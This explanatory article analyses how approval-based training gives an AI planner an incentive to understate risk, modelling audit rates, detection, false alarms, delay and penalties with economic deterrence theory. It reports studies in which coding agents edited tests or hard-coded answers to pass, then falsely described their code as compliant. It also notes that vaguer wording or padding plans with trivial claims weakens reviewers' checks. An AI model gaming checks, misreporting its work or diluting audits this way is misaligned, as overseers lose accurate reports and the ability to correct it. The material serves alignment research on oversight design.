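# How Audit Rates, Reviewer Expertise, Feedback Delay and Penalties Affect an AI Planner's Incentive to Understate Risk

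## Why training on approval rewards a planner for understating risk

An AI planner writes plans for people or other programs to carry out, such as moving a company's database to new servers or restructuring a large codebase. A usable plan lists the steps and also states the risks and drawbacks, such as a failure probability, hours of downtime, or a side effect on another system. Each such statement that somebody could check is a claim. A reviewer, either a person or another AI model, reads the plan and its claims, then approves or rejects the plan. In approval-based training, developers use these verdicts to train the planner. Because the verdict depends on claims the planner wrote itself, a plan that understates its risks and drawbacks will tend to do better.

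Suppose a planner proposes a database migration and attaches 20 claims (the numbers in this example are invented). Nineteen of them cover routine matters such as running time and disk space. The other claim, which decides the outcome, gives the chance that the migration loses data. The planner has read the logs of earlier migrations, which support a figure of 1%. If the plan states 1%, the reviewer approves it 50% of the time. If it states 0.1% and changes nothing else, the reviewer approves it 80% of the time. The lower figure is an understatement, meaning a claim that puts risk or cost below what the planner's own information supports. It implies one expected data loss in a thousand such migrations, when the planner's information supports ten.

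### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. The simplest way to use a reviewer is to set the reward to 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. The honest migration plan then gets an average reward of 0.5, and the understated one gets 0.8. The difference of 0.3 is the approval gain, written b, which is the extra expected reward for an understatement that nobody checks.

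People read slowly, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict reviewers' judgments, and use its output as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method, in which reviewers see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. The reward model gives each response a score r, and the method assumes that a reviewer prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training then minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the comparisons, so only differences between scores matter. If reviewers who saw the two migration plans side by side picked the understated one 70% of the time, a well-fitted reward model would score it about 0.85 higher, since ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Developers could also fit the model to approve-or-reject labels, and it would then learn the approval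 rates themselves, 0.8 and 0.5. Neither calculation includes the real chance of losing data. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and in this case the proxy is fitted to the judgments of a reviewer who relied on the planner's own figures.

Some approval schemes have this weakness to a lesser degree. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a control loop in which one component proposes an action, a separate verifier estimates its risk, and uncertain cases go to a human together with that estimate. When a planner annotates its own plan, the human instead gets the risk estimate from the same component that proposed the plan.

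The problem also remains in a method designed to make approval safer. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train agents on an overseer's forecast of how useful an action will be, and never on the action's observed consequences. The forecast can come from human scores, a reward model or AI approvers. The method removes the incentive for tricks that take several steps to work, such as tampering early with the tools that will later judge the work. It does not prevent what they call single-step reward hacking, where one undesired action scores well by itself, and they say the agent still has an incentive to make a human rater expect good outcomes. They also warn that letting the agent explain its action before the overseer scores it can make single-step hacking more likely. A plan with annotated claims is such an explanation. Reviewers can check the annotations, but the planner can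 also use them to understate risk.

### What an incentive is for a trained model

A planner has an incentive to understate risk if training on the reward signal makes it more likely to do so. The planner doesn't have to want anything or reason about reward.

In a simplified model, the planner writes the 0.1% figure with probability p and the 1% figure otherwise, and a single adjustable parameter θ controls p through the logistic function, p = σ(θ). The expected reward is 0.8p + 0.5(1 − p), or 0.5 + 0.3p. Its slope with respect to θ is 0.3 · p(1 − p), which is positive for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so an algorithm that climbs this slope keeps raising p. The slope is about 0.014 at p = 5% and 0.075 at p = 50%, so θ rises about five times faster at 50% than at 5%. At p = 0 the slope is zero, because a planner that never writes the low figure is never rewarded for it. As long as the planner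 sometimes writes the low figure and that figure is approved more often, p rises even if the planner never reasons about the reviewer.

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) defends this way of talking by disputing the assumption that a model trained on reward must end up pursuing reward. Turner argues that, in common policy-gradient algorithms, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that selection for reward selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward. In the migration example, low risk figures accompany approval, so a planner could learn to write them as a habit of style. Some models do reason about who will grade them, as evidence below shows, and the operational definition covers those models too.

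Understating risk is also easier than reducing it. A planner could raise its approval rate honestly by designing a safer migration, with a tested rollback and a staged copy, but that is much harder than changing a stated risk from 1% to 0.1%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical failures in reinforcement learning, describes the same asymmetry in mathematics training. When a model cannot yet solve the problems but can easily put a number in the required box, it learns to fill in the box while its accuracy stays near zero. Training reinforces whichever rewarded behavior the model can already produce, and even a planner with mediocre engineering skills can reword a claim.

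### Honest error and learned optimism

A planner understates risk when it reports a lower figure than it estimates, but a reported figure can also be too low for other reasons. If the logs had supported 0.1% and the planner had reported 0.1%, a true rate of 1% would make the report an honest error. Training can also lead the planner to misjudge the evidence, so that it reads logs supporting 1%, estimates 0.1%, and reports that estimate faithfully.

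AI agents often overestimate their chances of success even when nobody's approval depends on the estimate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents read-only access to the code for 100 demanding software tasks and asked them to estimate their probability of success before starting work. The estimates exceeded the true success rates by 35 percentage points for GPT-5.2-Codex, 37 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 77 for Gemini 3 Pro, which put its chances at 99% on average and succeeded 22% of the time. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports gaps on terminal tasks ranging from 13 points for GLM-5.2 to 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. All the models lowered their predictions on the harder of its two benchmarks, but by less than their success rates fell.

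Not all of this optimism should be treated as honest error, because some of it may come from the post-training these models had undergone before they were tested. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews work which found that reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct, and so train overconfidence into the model they score. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies a small set of internal components that make a model express high confidence with little regard to correctness, though it studied only instruction-tuned models and leaves the comparison with earlier checkpoints to future work. More direct evidence comes from *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), which varied the rewards for right and wrong answers as a function of stated confidence. Models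 tended to become overconfident or underconfident depending on which the reward scheme favoured.

Approval gives understatement and learned optimism the same reward of 0.3, so the distinction between them doesn't affect the incentive. Existing optimism also helps understatement develop, because it produces low figures that approval can then reinforce. The distinction matters a good deal for detection, because comparing the planner's reasoning with its claim can expose an understatement but won't reveal that the estimate itself has become too optimistic.

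### Agents that misdescribe their own work

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) gives a fairly clear answer to whether current agents write reports that their own reasoning contradicts. The study used criminological theories of human offending to examine reward hacking, the practice of scoring well by means the designer did not intend. Ozer and Nti wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with a specification and five tests. One test in each task contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass all five. In the palindrome task, the specification required the agent to ignore case and punctuation, but one test passed only if the agent's code rejected "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The agent had to follow the specification, could not edit the tests, and was told that the task counted as accepted when all tests passed.

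Five models attempted every task under three levels of pressure (none, repeated failure with criticism, and a threat of shutdown), with and without a notice that a human auditor would review every file change, for a total of 600 episodes. Ozer and Nti later added two models and 240 episodes as an exploratory extension. They counted an episode as cheating if the agent edited the test file or distorted its solution so that the faulty test passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated and reported the bad test in 238 of their 240 episodes. The other five models cheated in 467 episodes.

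Two AI judges then read the reasoning, code and final report from each of the 467, and a label counted only when both assigned it. In 97% of the episodes the agent's reasoning had recognised the conflict. Only 30% of the reports explained it clearly, and 22% stated or implied that the rule-breaking code complied with the specification. The average conceals a wide spread:

| Model | Cheating episodes (of 120) | Report explained the conflict clearly | Report presented the code as compliant |
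|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 18% | 15% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 36% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 29% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0% | 53% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 84% | 0% |

Gemini accounts for 64 of the 101 misleading reports. Without it, the share falls from 22% to about 11%. Much of the remaining concealment was in the phrasing. One GPT-5.6 report described a hard-coded wrong answer in a temperature converter as the test suite's "calibration expectation", which mentions the special case but omits that it breaks the rule. In 35% of the cheating episodes, the agent considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice.

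In the registered analysis, the auditor notice was associated with less cheating, but the effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. With the notice, cheating fell from 97% to 75% of episodes for GPT-5.6 and from 95% to 43% for Kimi K3, but hardly changed for DeepSeek and Qwen. Asking the models in advance would not have revealed the problem, since GPT-5.6 had refused every shortcut in 200 hypothetical dilemmas.

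These percentages are tentative because Ozer and Nti designed the coding of the reports after reading the transcripts, no human checked it, and one of the judges was GPT-5.6 itself. The behaviour also depended on an ambiguous instruction. When they added guidance that the specification takes priority over a contradicting test, there was no cheating in 280 further episodes. More important for a planner, the study covers reports on finished code rather than forecasts in plans. A reviewer can run code to see whether it follows the specification, but running a migration once doesn't reveal whether the risk was 1% or 0.1%. Ozer and Nti also tested existing models without training them on approval, so the study shows that agents will misdescribe work they have reason to know is flawed, but not how much approval training adds to this. More direct evidence on that question comes from experiments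 that trained models on evaluators' approval and found that the models misled the evaluators.

### What the reviewer does not evaluate

In 1991, the economists Holmström and Milgrom showed that a worker with several tasks shifts effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang (2026) extend this result to AI systems trained on reward models in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*.

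In Wang and Huang's model, a piece of work has N dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only K of them. Dimension i is worth wᵢ to the person who commissioned the work, and the evaluation rewards it by rᵢ if it is covered. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation, as opposed to the commissioner's real aims, drives the AI's behaviour. The AI then splits a fixed amount of effort as if a covered dimension were worth λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ and an uncovered one only (1 − λ)wᵢ. Wang and Huang need the behaviour to fit this formula, but make no claim about what happens inside the AI.

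Suppose the migration plan has two dimensions, and the reviewer can judge its presentation but not the accuracy of its risk figure. If both true values and the reward weight are 1 and λ is 0.5, presentation counts for 1 and accuracy for 0.5 in the planner's reward. If quality on each dimension grows with the square root of effort, the best use of ten hours is five on each, but the planner spends eight on presentation and two on accuracy.

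Neglect alone could make the risk estimate too high or too low. The estimate is biased downward because the reviewer rewards plans that look safe. Wang and Huang describe a parallel in sycophancy, where the reward puts too much weight on pleasing raters if they struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a pleasing wrong one. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox (2026)* suggests a case closer to planning, in which trading systems that optimise risk-adjusted return can learn to hide rare catastrophic losses behind steady small gains. The paper offers this as an analogy for future work and did not test it.

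A single overall score would distort nothing if it weighed every dimension in proportion to its true worth, so Wang and Huang go too far in treating any such score as covering only one dimension, however thorough the evaluator. An approve-or-reject verdict does harm because of what the reviewer fails to weigh, not because it is a single output. Wang and Huang also leave measuring the distortion to later experiments. Their result on tools is more useful here. Each pair of tools that interact adds something to evaluate, so the number of dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, and coverage shrinks towards zero unless spending on evaluation keeps pace. When a plan uses more systems, reviewers will therefore take more of its claims on the planner's word.

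A developer can increase the planner's incentive to be accurate by checking its claims and penalizing false ones. Four features of the training determine how much of the 0.3 approval gain the expected penalty cancels: the share of the plan's claims that someone checks, how well the reviewer can judge them, how long it takes to learn whether they were true, and how large the penalty is for a caught misstatement.

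## When understating pays: the basic condition

Understating a risk benefits an AI planner when the approval gained is worth more than the expected penalties. Economists have compared gains with expected penalties since the 1960s to study why people break laws. Their models give the condition for an AI planner once they are extended to include checks that miss false claims, checks that reject true ones, and delayed penalties.

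### From crime and tax evasion to a planner's claims

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated an offence as a gamble. The offender gains an income Y, which includes any satisfaction converted into money. With probability c the offence ends in a conviction and a punishment equivalent to losing S. If U(x) is the value a person places on an amount x, the offence is worth

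c · U(Y − S) + (1 − c) · U(Y)

and the person commits it when this exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. A risk-neutral person cares only about the average outcome, so U(x) = x and the expression reduces to Y − cS. If the alternative brings nothing, crime pays when Y is greater than cS. Becker added that this approach doesn't require perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation, so it can also describe a planner that never reasons about reward.

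In 1972, Allingham and Sandmo built a similar model of tax evasion, which Rablen regards as little more than a specific application of Becker's analysis. It fits a planner more closely than Becker's model does, because the offence is a false report to an authority that has to investigate to learn the truth. Sandmo restates the model in his survey *An Evasive Topic*. Each dollar of hidden income saves the taxpayer the ordinary tax t. The authority discovers it with probability c and charges a penalty rate k, which covers the tax owed and a surcharge. The expected gain per hidden dollar is t − ck, so evasion pays when t is greater than ck. This condition holds however much the taxpayer dislikes risk, because it concerns the first dollar hidden, and only the expected gain matters for so small a gamble. Dislike of risk affects how many more dollars the taxpayer hides.

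If the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, hiding income pays whenever the chance of discovery is below one half. Sandmo puts realistic audit frequencies well below 10%, so the model seems to predict that almost everyone evades tax. One reason he gives why they don't is that employers report wages to the tax authority, which makes discovery nearly certain for most workers. Taxpayers may also overestimate the chance of an audit or feel guilty about cheating.

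A developer can't rely on a planner overestimating the audit rate to keep it from understating risk. How often training penalizes the planner depends on the actual checks, not on how many the planner expects. Such a planner would still receive the approval gain whenever it understated risk and nobody checked.

### Missed errors, false alarms and delay

In the migration example, the planner can state the 1% risk of data loss that its logs support, or it can state 0.1% and get an approval gain b of 0.3. The economists' models use one probability for the whole path from offence to punishment, and Sandmo notes that the tax model treats discovery as equivalent to conviction. For a planner, it helps to split this path into two steps. The reviewer checks the claim with probability q (the audit rate), and a check exposes a false claim with probability d (the detection power). The reviewer therefore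 catches an understatement with probability qd.

When a claim fails a check, the planner loses a total reward of L, including any approval gain the developer takes back. If the truth comes out late, only a share w of that loss reaches the training update for the claim that caused it. The planner therefore loses qdwL on average for each understatement.

Checks also go wrong in the other direction. With probability f, the false-alarm rate, a check condemns a claim that is true, and an honest claim then loses qfwL on average. If R is the expected reward for the honest plan before any penalties, the two versions earn:

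- Honest: R − qfwL
- Understated: R + b − qdwL

The second minus the first is the pressure to understate:

**pressure = b − q(d − f)wL**

The planner gains by understating risk when b exceeds q(d − f)wL. R no longer appears in this condition, so how generous or strict reviewers are overall doesn't matter, as long as the gap in approval between the two versions stays the same.

The false-alarm rate appears with a minus sign because training compares two ways of writing the same claim, and a penalty that falls equally on both favors neither. Suppose a check flagged half of all false claims and half of all true ones. A larger penalty would then lower the expected reward for every claim without making honesty more attractive. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) describe the same result in the standard economic theory of law enforcement, where convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence just as much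 as acquitting a guilty one. For the planner, a rise of ten percentage points in the false-alarm rate cancels the effect of an equal rise in the detection rate.

With the numbers used below, false alarms also make the planner lose an average of about 0.019 for each true claim, or about 0.36 for the 19 routine claims in the migration plan. This loss is the same whether the remaining claim is honest or understated, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. But the planner could reduce it by writing fewer checkable claims, an option that the basic model leaves out.

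Honest mistakes weaken the comparison too. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI solver under an AI auditor and derives the same d − f term, multiplied by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the chance that an answer turns out the opposite of what the solver intended. If a planner's honest claims are wrong 10% of the time and its understatements happen to be right 10% of the time, the expected penalty falls by a fifth. The basic condition sets ε to zero, so it somewhat overestimates the expected penalty for a planner with poor estimates.

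Comparisons between audit schemes depend on whether L includes only the fine or also the points an audit takes back. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models under audits based on Allingham and Sandmo's theory. One reward model gave the everyday score, and the average of two stronger ones stood in for true quality. A random audit replaced the everyday score with the true-quality score, then charged a fine in proportion to any excess above a tolerance. Suppose a response scores 2 points more than it deserves, the tolerance is 1 point, and the fine rate is 5. An audit takes back the 2 points and charges another 5, so L is 7, and auditing 10% of responses gives an expected penalty of 0.7. Doubling the audits to 20% and halving the fine rate to 2.5 leaves the expected fine at 0.5, but the expected penalty rises to 0.9 because twice as many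 responses lose their undeserved points. Wang and colleagues compare schemes with the same expected fine and say that Becker's model predicts they will deter equally. Strictly, that prediction holds only if the expected total loss, including the points taken back, is equal.

### The migration example in numbers

Suppose reviewers check a quarter of all claims (q = 0.25). A check exposes 70% of false claims (d = 0.7) and condemns 5% of true ones (f = 0.05). Feedback is prompt, so the whole penalty reaches the right update (w = 1), and a condemned claim loses 1.5 (L = 1.5). These numbers are invented, like the approval rates, but the checking is not lax, and the penalty is larger than the entire reward of 1 for an approved plan. The expected penalty is

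0.25 × (0.7 − 0.05) × 1 × 1.5 ≈ 0.244

This is less than the approval gain of 0.3, so understating still pays, by about 0.056.

To close the gap, the expected penalty has to rise by about 23%. The developer could raise the audit rate from 0.25 to about 0.31, d − f from 0.65 to 0.8, or the penalty from 1.5 to about 1.85. Raising all three by a little over 7% would have the same effect. In the basic model, the expected penalty is the product of q, d − f, w and L, so a given percentage change in any of them changes it by the same percentage.

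The equivalence applies to d − f, not to d and f separately. Improving detection by 10%, from 0.7 to 0.77, raises the expected penalty by nearly 11%, while cutting false alarms by 10%, from 0.05 to 0.045, raises it by less than 1%. Even with no false alarms, d − f would reach only 0.7, which isn't enough to make honesty the better choice here.

Delayed feedback can greatly weaken the effect of audits. If half the penalty never reaches the update for the claim that caused it, w is 0.5 and the expected penalty falls to about 0.122. The audit rate must then be about 0.62, twice the earlier figure, to remove the incentive to understate risk. In the original example, faster feedback can't make up for weak checks because w is already at its maximum of 1.

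The audit rate and d − f also can't exceed 1, so improving one factor won't always compensate for the others. If the penalty were 1.1 and reviewers checked a quarter of claims, perfect checks with immediate feedback would produce an expected penalty of only 0.275, and the planner would still gain by understating. The formula sets no upper limit on the penalty. The penalty is also easy to raise, since a developer only has to change a number in the scoring rule, whereas more checks take up reviewers' time. Becker's case for rare, large fines starts from this difference.

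### What the condition takes for granted

The formula uses one audit rate for both versions of the claim, but a reviewer may well check a plan more often if it states a 1% chance of losing data. If the reviewer checks the honest figure half the time and the low figure a tenth of the time, the term q(d − f) becomes 0.1 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.045, and the expected penalty drops from 0.244 to about 0.07. Similarly, a taxpayer's chance of being caught depends on whether the income comes from an employer or from a source that nobody else reports.

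The formula also treats d as a property of the reviewer, although it also depends on how the planner words the text. If vaguer wording cut detection from 0.7 to 0.4, the expected penalty would fall to about 0.13 at the same audit rate. A planner can find such wording by chance during training, and the reward will then reinforce it.

The frequency and size of penalties are interchangeable only under risk neutrality. In Becker's model, a person who likes risk responds more to a change in the probability of conviction than to an equal percentage change in the punishment, while a person who dislikes risk does the opposite. Becker cites studies of seven felonies in the United States, based on state data, in which the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect. He concluded that offenders tend to prefer risk in the range observed, though he inferred this from their responses and did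 not measure their attitudes directly. An algorithm that maximises average reward is risk-neutral in theory, so the assumption is a more natural starting point for a planner than for a human offender. Whether practical algorithms respond to rare, large penalties as the average implies has to be tested.

The example also assumes prompt feedback by setting w to 1, and even the version with delay uses the same w for every claim. A reviewer can learn within minutes how long a test migration takes, but it may take years of migrations to tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk. The claims that matter most to approval may therefore have the smallest w.

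The last assumption is that the reviewer is committed and keeps checking at the stated rate even after months without finding a false claim. Most people would start to skip checks at that point, and an AI auditor that loses reward for each check would learn to do the same. In the basic model, the developer sets q at a fixed value, so it can't fall in response to the planner's good behaviour.

### Why training responds gradually

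The condition has a sharp threshold, but a trained planner doesn't switch from complete honesty to constant understatement at that threshold. Developers often add a KL penalty to the training objective, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting behaviour. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A number β sets the penalty's strength.

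Suppose the planner writes the low figure with probability p₀ before training and p afterwards. Leaving out terms that don't depend on p, training tries to maximise

p · pressure − β[p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

The bracket is zero when p equals p₀ and grows as they separate. At the best value of p, a small further increase in understating brings in exactly as much reward as it costs in KL penalty. Setting the slope to zero gives

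ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) = pressure/β

and therefore

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × exp(pressure/β)

The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds of understating. The optimal policy multiplies the starting odds by exp(pressure/β), so equal increases in pressure multiply the odds by the same factor.

The table applies this formula to the migration example with a starting rate of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The results are illustrations, not predictions for any real system.

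| Audit rate q | Pressure | Rate with β = 0.01 | Rate with β = 0.05 | Rate with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | over 99.9% | 98% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 0.056 | 97% | 25.5% | 13% |
| 0.308 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | −0.188 | under 0.001% | 0.3% | 4% |

With β = 0.05, checking a quarter of claims cuts the understatement rate from 98% to about 25.5%, even though the planner still benefits from understating. A developer who checked only whether the pressure was positive would miss most of that improvement. Stopping at the threshold would also be a mistake, because training there doesn't push the planner to change its behavior, and the original 10% understatement rate remains. Reducing the rate to 1% requires an audit rate of about 0.43.

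In Sandmo's account, a taxpayer with a bad conscience stays honest until the expected profit from cheating exceeds some minimum, so conscience raises the threshold for cheating. The KL penalty does not raise the threshold for understating, because it is almost zero for the first small step away from the starting behaviour. Any positive pressure to understate therefore produces some extra understatement, and β determines how much.

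The value of β matters only relative to the size of the rewards, because doubling both leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Wang and colleagues used β = 0.005 in their main runs and did single runs at 0.01 and 0.05, but they measured reward in standard deviations, so their values don't translate directly into this example. Their results suggest that training can reduce true quality more when the KL penalty is weaker. In an exploratory run at 0.001, true quality ended 0.067 standard deviations below its peak, compared with at most 0.007 in the runs at 0.01 and 0.05. These differences are small and rest on very few runs.

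The formula also assumes that expected reward doesn't vary among understated plans or among honest ones. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the more general case, in which the shift depends on an exponential average of the rewards within each group. This average gives the highest-reward examples much more weight, so a few unusually persuasive understatements can matter more than the typical one. Suppose half of the understated plans earn 0.1 more than their group's average and half earn 0.1 less, while the honest plans don't vary. At q = 0.25 and β = 0.05, the optimal rate of understatement rises from about 25.5% to 56%, although the average pressure hasn't changed.

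In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, the shift also scales with p₀(1 − p₀), where p₀ is the starting rate, so the reward has little to amplify in a model that almost never produces the behaviour before training. This protection weakens when the reward is large relative to β. With β = 0.05, a planner that starts at 0.1% stays near 0.3% when q = 0.25, but the optimum without checks is 29%.

Real training may not reach any of these optima, because it runs for a limited number of steps on noisy samples and changes parameters that affect many other behaviours. In the simplified planner described earlier, the slope that drives learning is the pressure multiplied by p(1 − p). At a starting rate of p = 10%, that slope is 0.027 without checks and about 0.005 when reviewers check a quarter of claims, so understatement at first grows roughly a fifth as fast with checks. The KL penalty doesn't slow the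 first step, because its slope is zero at the starting point.

In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, the share of the reward gain unsupported by true quality rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. A developer who stopped such a run early would have seen little wrong with the reward. Understatement could also grow too slowly for a short test to detect, so a flat rate in such a test doesn't establish that the expected penalty exceeds the approval gain.

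## From the share of claims checked to the chance of being caught

The audit rate q applies to a single claim, but developers usually set how many claims a reviewer checks in each plan and how the reviewer picks them. Depending on how the reviewer picks claims, five checks per plan can give the claim about data loss a 25% chance of being checked, a 100% chance, or no chance.

### Drawing five claims out of twenty

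Suppose the reviewer picks 5 of the migration plan's 20 claims at random and never picks the same claim twice, which statisticians call drawing without replacement. If a plan has N claims, M of them understated, and the reviewer checks n, the chance that the sample contains exactly k understated claims is

C(M, k) · C(N − M, n − k) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. This is the hypergeometric distribution. The denominator counts every possible sample, and there are 15,504 ways to pick 5 claims out of 20. The numerator counts the samples with k understated claims and n − k honest ones.

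If only the data-loss claim is understated, 11,628 of the 15,504 possible samples miss it, so the reviewer checks it 25% of the time. If three claims are understated, the sample misses all of them with probability (15/20) × (14/19) × (13/18), or about 40%, because all three must be among the 15 unchecked claims. The reviewer therefore checks at least one of the three about 60% of the time.

With a detection power d of 0.7, the chance of exposing the single understatement is 0.25 × 0.7, or 17.5%. If there are three understatements and the sample contains k of them, the reviewer exposes none with probability 0.3 to the power k. Averaged over the possible samples, the chance of exposing none is 55%, so the reviewer exposes at least one about 45% of the time.

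These figures depend on the length of the plan. A planner that added 20 trivial but true claims would halve the audit rate for the data-loss claim to 12.5%, and the expected penalty would fall from 0.244 to about 0.122. Checking a fixed share of claims instead of a fixed number would prevent this, but longer plans would take more of the reviewer's time.

### Finding errors and deterring them

Auditors use discovery sampling when a single error, such as a forged invoice, would be enough to change their conclusions. They calculate how many random items they must examine to be 95% sure of finding at least one error if a given share of all items is wrong. When 5% of a large population is wrong, the chance that n random items are all correct is about 0.95 to the power n. This chance first falls below 5% at n = 59, so the auditors must examine 59 items.

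The rule works well for a large population but badly for a single plan. In a plan with 20 claims, an error rate of 5% means one false claim, and the reviewer would have to check 19 claims to have a 95% chance of reaching it. Now suppose a planner understates only the decisive claim in each of 1,000 such plans. The error rate is still 5%, but a random sample of 59 of the 20,000 claims would have about a 95% chance of including an understated one.

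Imperfect checks require a larger sample. With d = 0.7, the developer needs to check 85 claims instead of 59. About three of the 85 checks would catch a false claim, and about four would wrongly flag a true one, since the false-alarm rate is 5%. The developer would have to recheck every flagged claim before concluding that the planner understates risk.

A discovery sample also barely deters the planner through its reward. Checking 59 claims out of 20,000 gives an audit rate of 0.3% and an expected penalty of about 0.003, roughly a hundredth of the approval gain. The developer would learn that the planner understates risk, but training would keep reinforcing the understatement until the developer stopped the run or changed the reward.

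### Penalties per claim and per plan

Suppose the planner could gain the same extra 0.3 of approval by understating three routine figures, each worth 0.1, and reporting the data-loss figure accurately. If each claim judged to be understated drew a separate penalty, the expected penalty would be three times 0.244, or 0.731, which is more than the gain. Understating only the data-loss figure carries an expected penalty of 0.244, which is less than the 0.3 gained. Random checks therefore deter understatement spread over many claims better than a single decisive understatement.

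A developer could instead penalise the plan as a whole, deducting 1.5 only once, however many claims the checks flag. The table compares the two schemes for five random checks, with the same detection power and false-alarm rate as before. The last two columns give the expected penalty beyond what an honest plan loses through false alarms.

| Understated claims | Sample reaches at least one | Checks expose at least one | Added penalty, charged per claim | Added penalty, charged per plan |
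|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 17.5% | 0.244 | 0.199 |
| 2 | 45% | 32% | 0.488 | 0.368 |
| 3 | 60% | 45% | 0.731 | 0.513 |

A whole-plan penalty of the same size is weaker throughout. It also weakens with each further understatement, because a plan that has already failed can't be penalized again. The first false claim adds 0.199 to the expected penalty, and the third adds only 0.145. A planner that gains enough from one decisive understatement to accept the risk can then add smaller ones, each of which raises the expected penalty by less.

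False alarms also do more damage when the penalty applies to the whole plan. A reviewer who checks five claims fails 23% of completely honest plans, and one who checks all 20 fails 64%. Going from 5 checks to 20 quadruples the added penalty for one understatement, from 0.244 to 0.975, when the developer penalizes each claim separately. When the developer penalizes the whole plan, the added penalty rises only from 0.199 to 0.368, because most honest plans now fail as well.

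Taking back a plan's entire reward makes sense when one badly wrong claim can make the whole migration a mistake. It is also simpler, since many training methods give each output a single number. But penalizing the whole plan lowers the probability of everything in it, including its 19 honest claims. This averages out over many plans, though it makes learning noisier. Penalizing claims separately avoids the problem only if the training algorithm applies each penalty to the text of the claim that caused it. If the developer instead subtracts the total of the penalties from the plan's reward, that again lowers the probability of the honest claims too.

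### Weighting the sample by consequence

Financial auditors usually give a $50,000 invoice a higher chance of being checked than a $50 one. In monetary-unit sampling, they treat every recorded dollar as a separate item. They count through the dollars from a random starting point, select one at regular intervals, and examine the invoice that contains it. Invoices at least as large as the interval are always checked, and a smaller invoice's chance of being checked is proportional to its value.

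A reviewer can do the same with the harm a wrong claim would cause. Suppose the data-loss claim carries 40 points out of 100 and the other 19 claims share the remaining 60 equally. With five checks, the interval is 20 points, so the reviewer always checks the data-loss claim. Its expected penalty rises from 0.244 to 0.975, more than three times the approval gain. If the reviewer spreads the other four checks over the 19 routine claims, the audit rate for each falls only from 25% to 21%.

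If detection and penalties are the same for every claim, the audit rate needed to make an understatement unprofitable is proportional to its approval gain. In that case, checks meant to deter understatement should be weighted by approval gain rather than by harm. The two weightings will often be similar, because reviewers tend to care about serious harm. But a reviewer with a tight budget might approve far more plans after seeing a low cost estimate, and a sample weighted by harm would then check cost estimates too rarely.

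In auditing, monetary-unit sampling works better for detecting overstated assets than understated debts, because an understated debt has fewer recorded dollars to select and a debt missing from the books has none. The same problem arises if a reviewer weights each of a planner's claims by the expected loss the planner states. Changing the stated risk of data loss from 1% to 0.1% would cut the claim's weight from 40 points to 4, and its chance of being checked from certainty to about 31%. The expected penalty would then barely cancel the approval gain. The weights should come from something the planner doesn't write, such as the value of the data in the database, because any rule that reacts to the planner's report gives it a way to influence the checks.

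### Checking every plan by machine

Sampling is unnecessary when a program can easily check every claim. In *AUDITPLAN*, Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal (2026) trained small language models to write a short structured plan before answering a user's request. The plan labels the request as harmless, as an attempt to get around the model's safety rules, or as an attempt to extract its hidden instructions. It then commits the model to answering, refusing or deflecting, and lists some constraints on the answer. In training, programs checked every plan for valid format, a correct label, a suitable action, and an answer that matched the action. In terms of the basic condition, q was 1 for these items.

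This is a fair example of checking every plan, but a narrow example of comparing plans with later behaviour. The later behaviour is the answer in the same output, and the comparison covers only the answer's type, such as whether a plan to refuse leads to a refusal. None of the four checks compares the answer with the listed constraints. The plans also contain no estimates of risk or cost, and the correct labels come from the dataset, so nobody has to wait for an outcome.

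The work is more useful as evidence on how to penalize a failed check. Jampani and colleagues compared two reward rules with identical checks. In one, a correct plan added points to the total. In the other, which works much like a whole-plan penalty, a safe answer earned 2 points with a correct plan and lost half a point with an incorrect one. On a model with 3 billion parameters, this stricter rule raised the share of correct labels from 58% to 72%, and the share of answers that matched the plan from 65% to 80%. The results for the stricter rule are averages of three training runs, while each result for the simpler rule is a single figure. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of penalizing the whole output from the effect of larger rewards and penalties.

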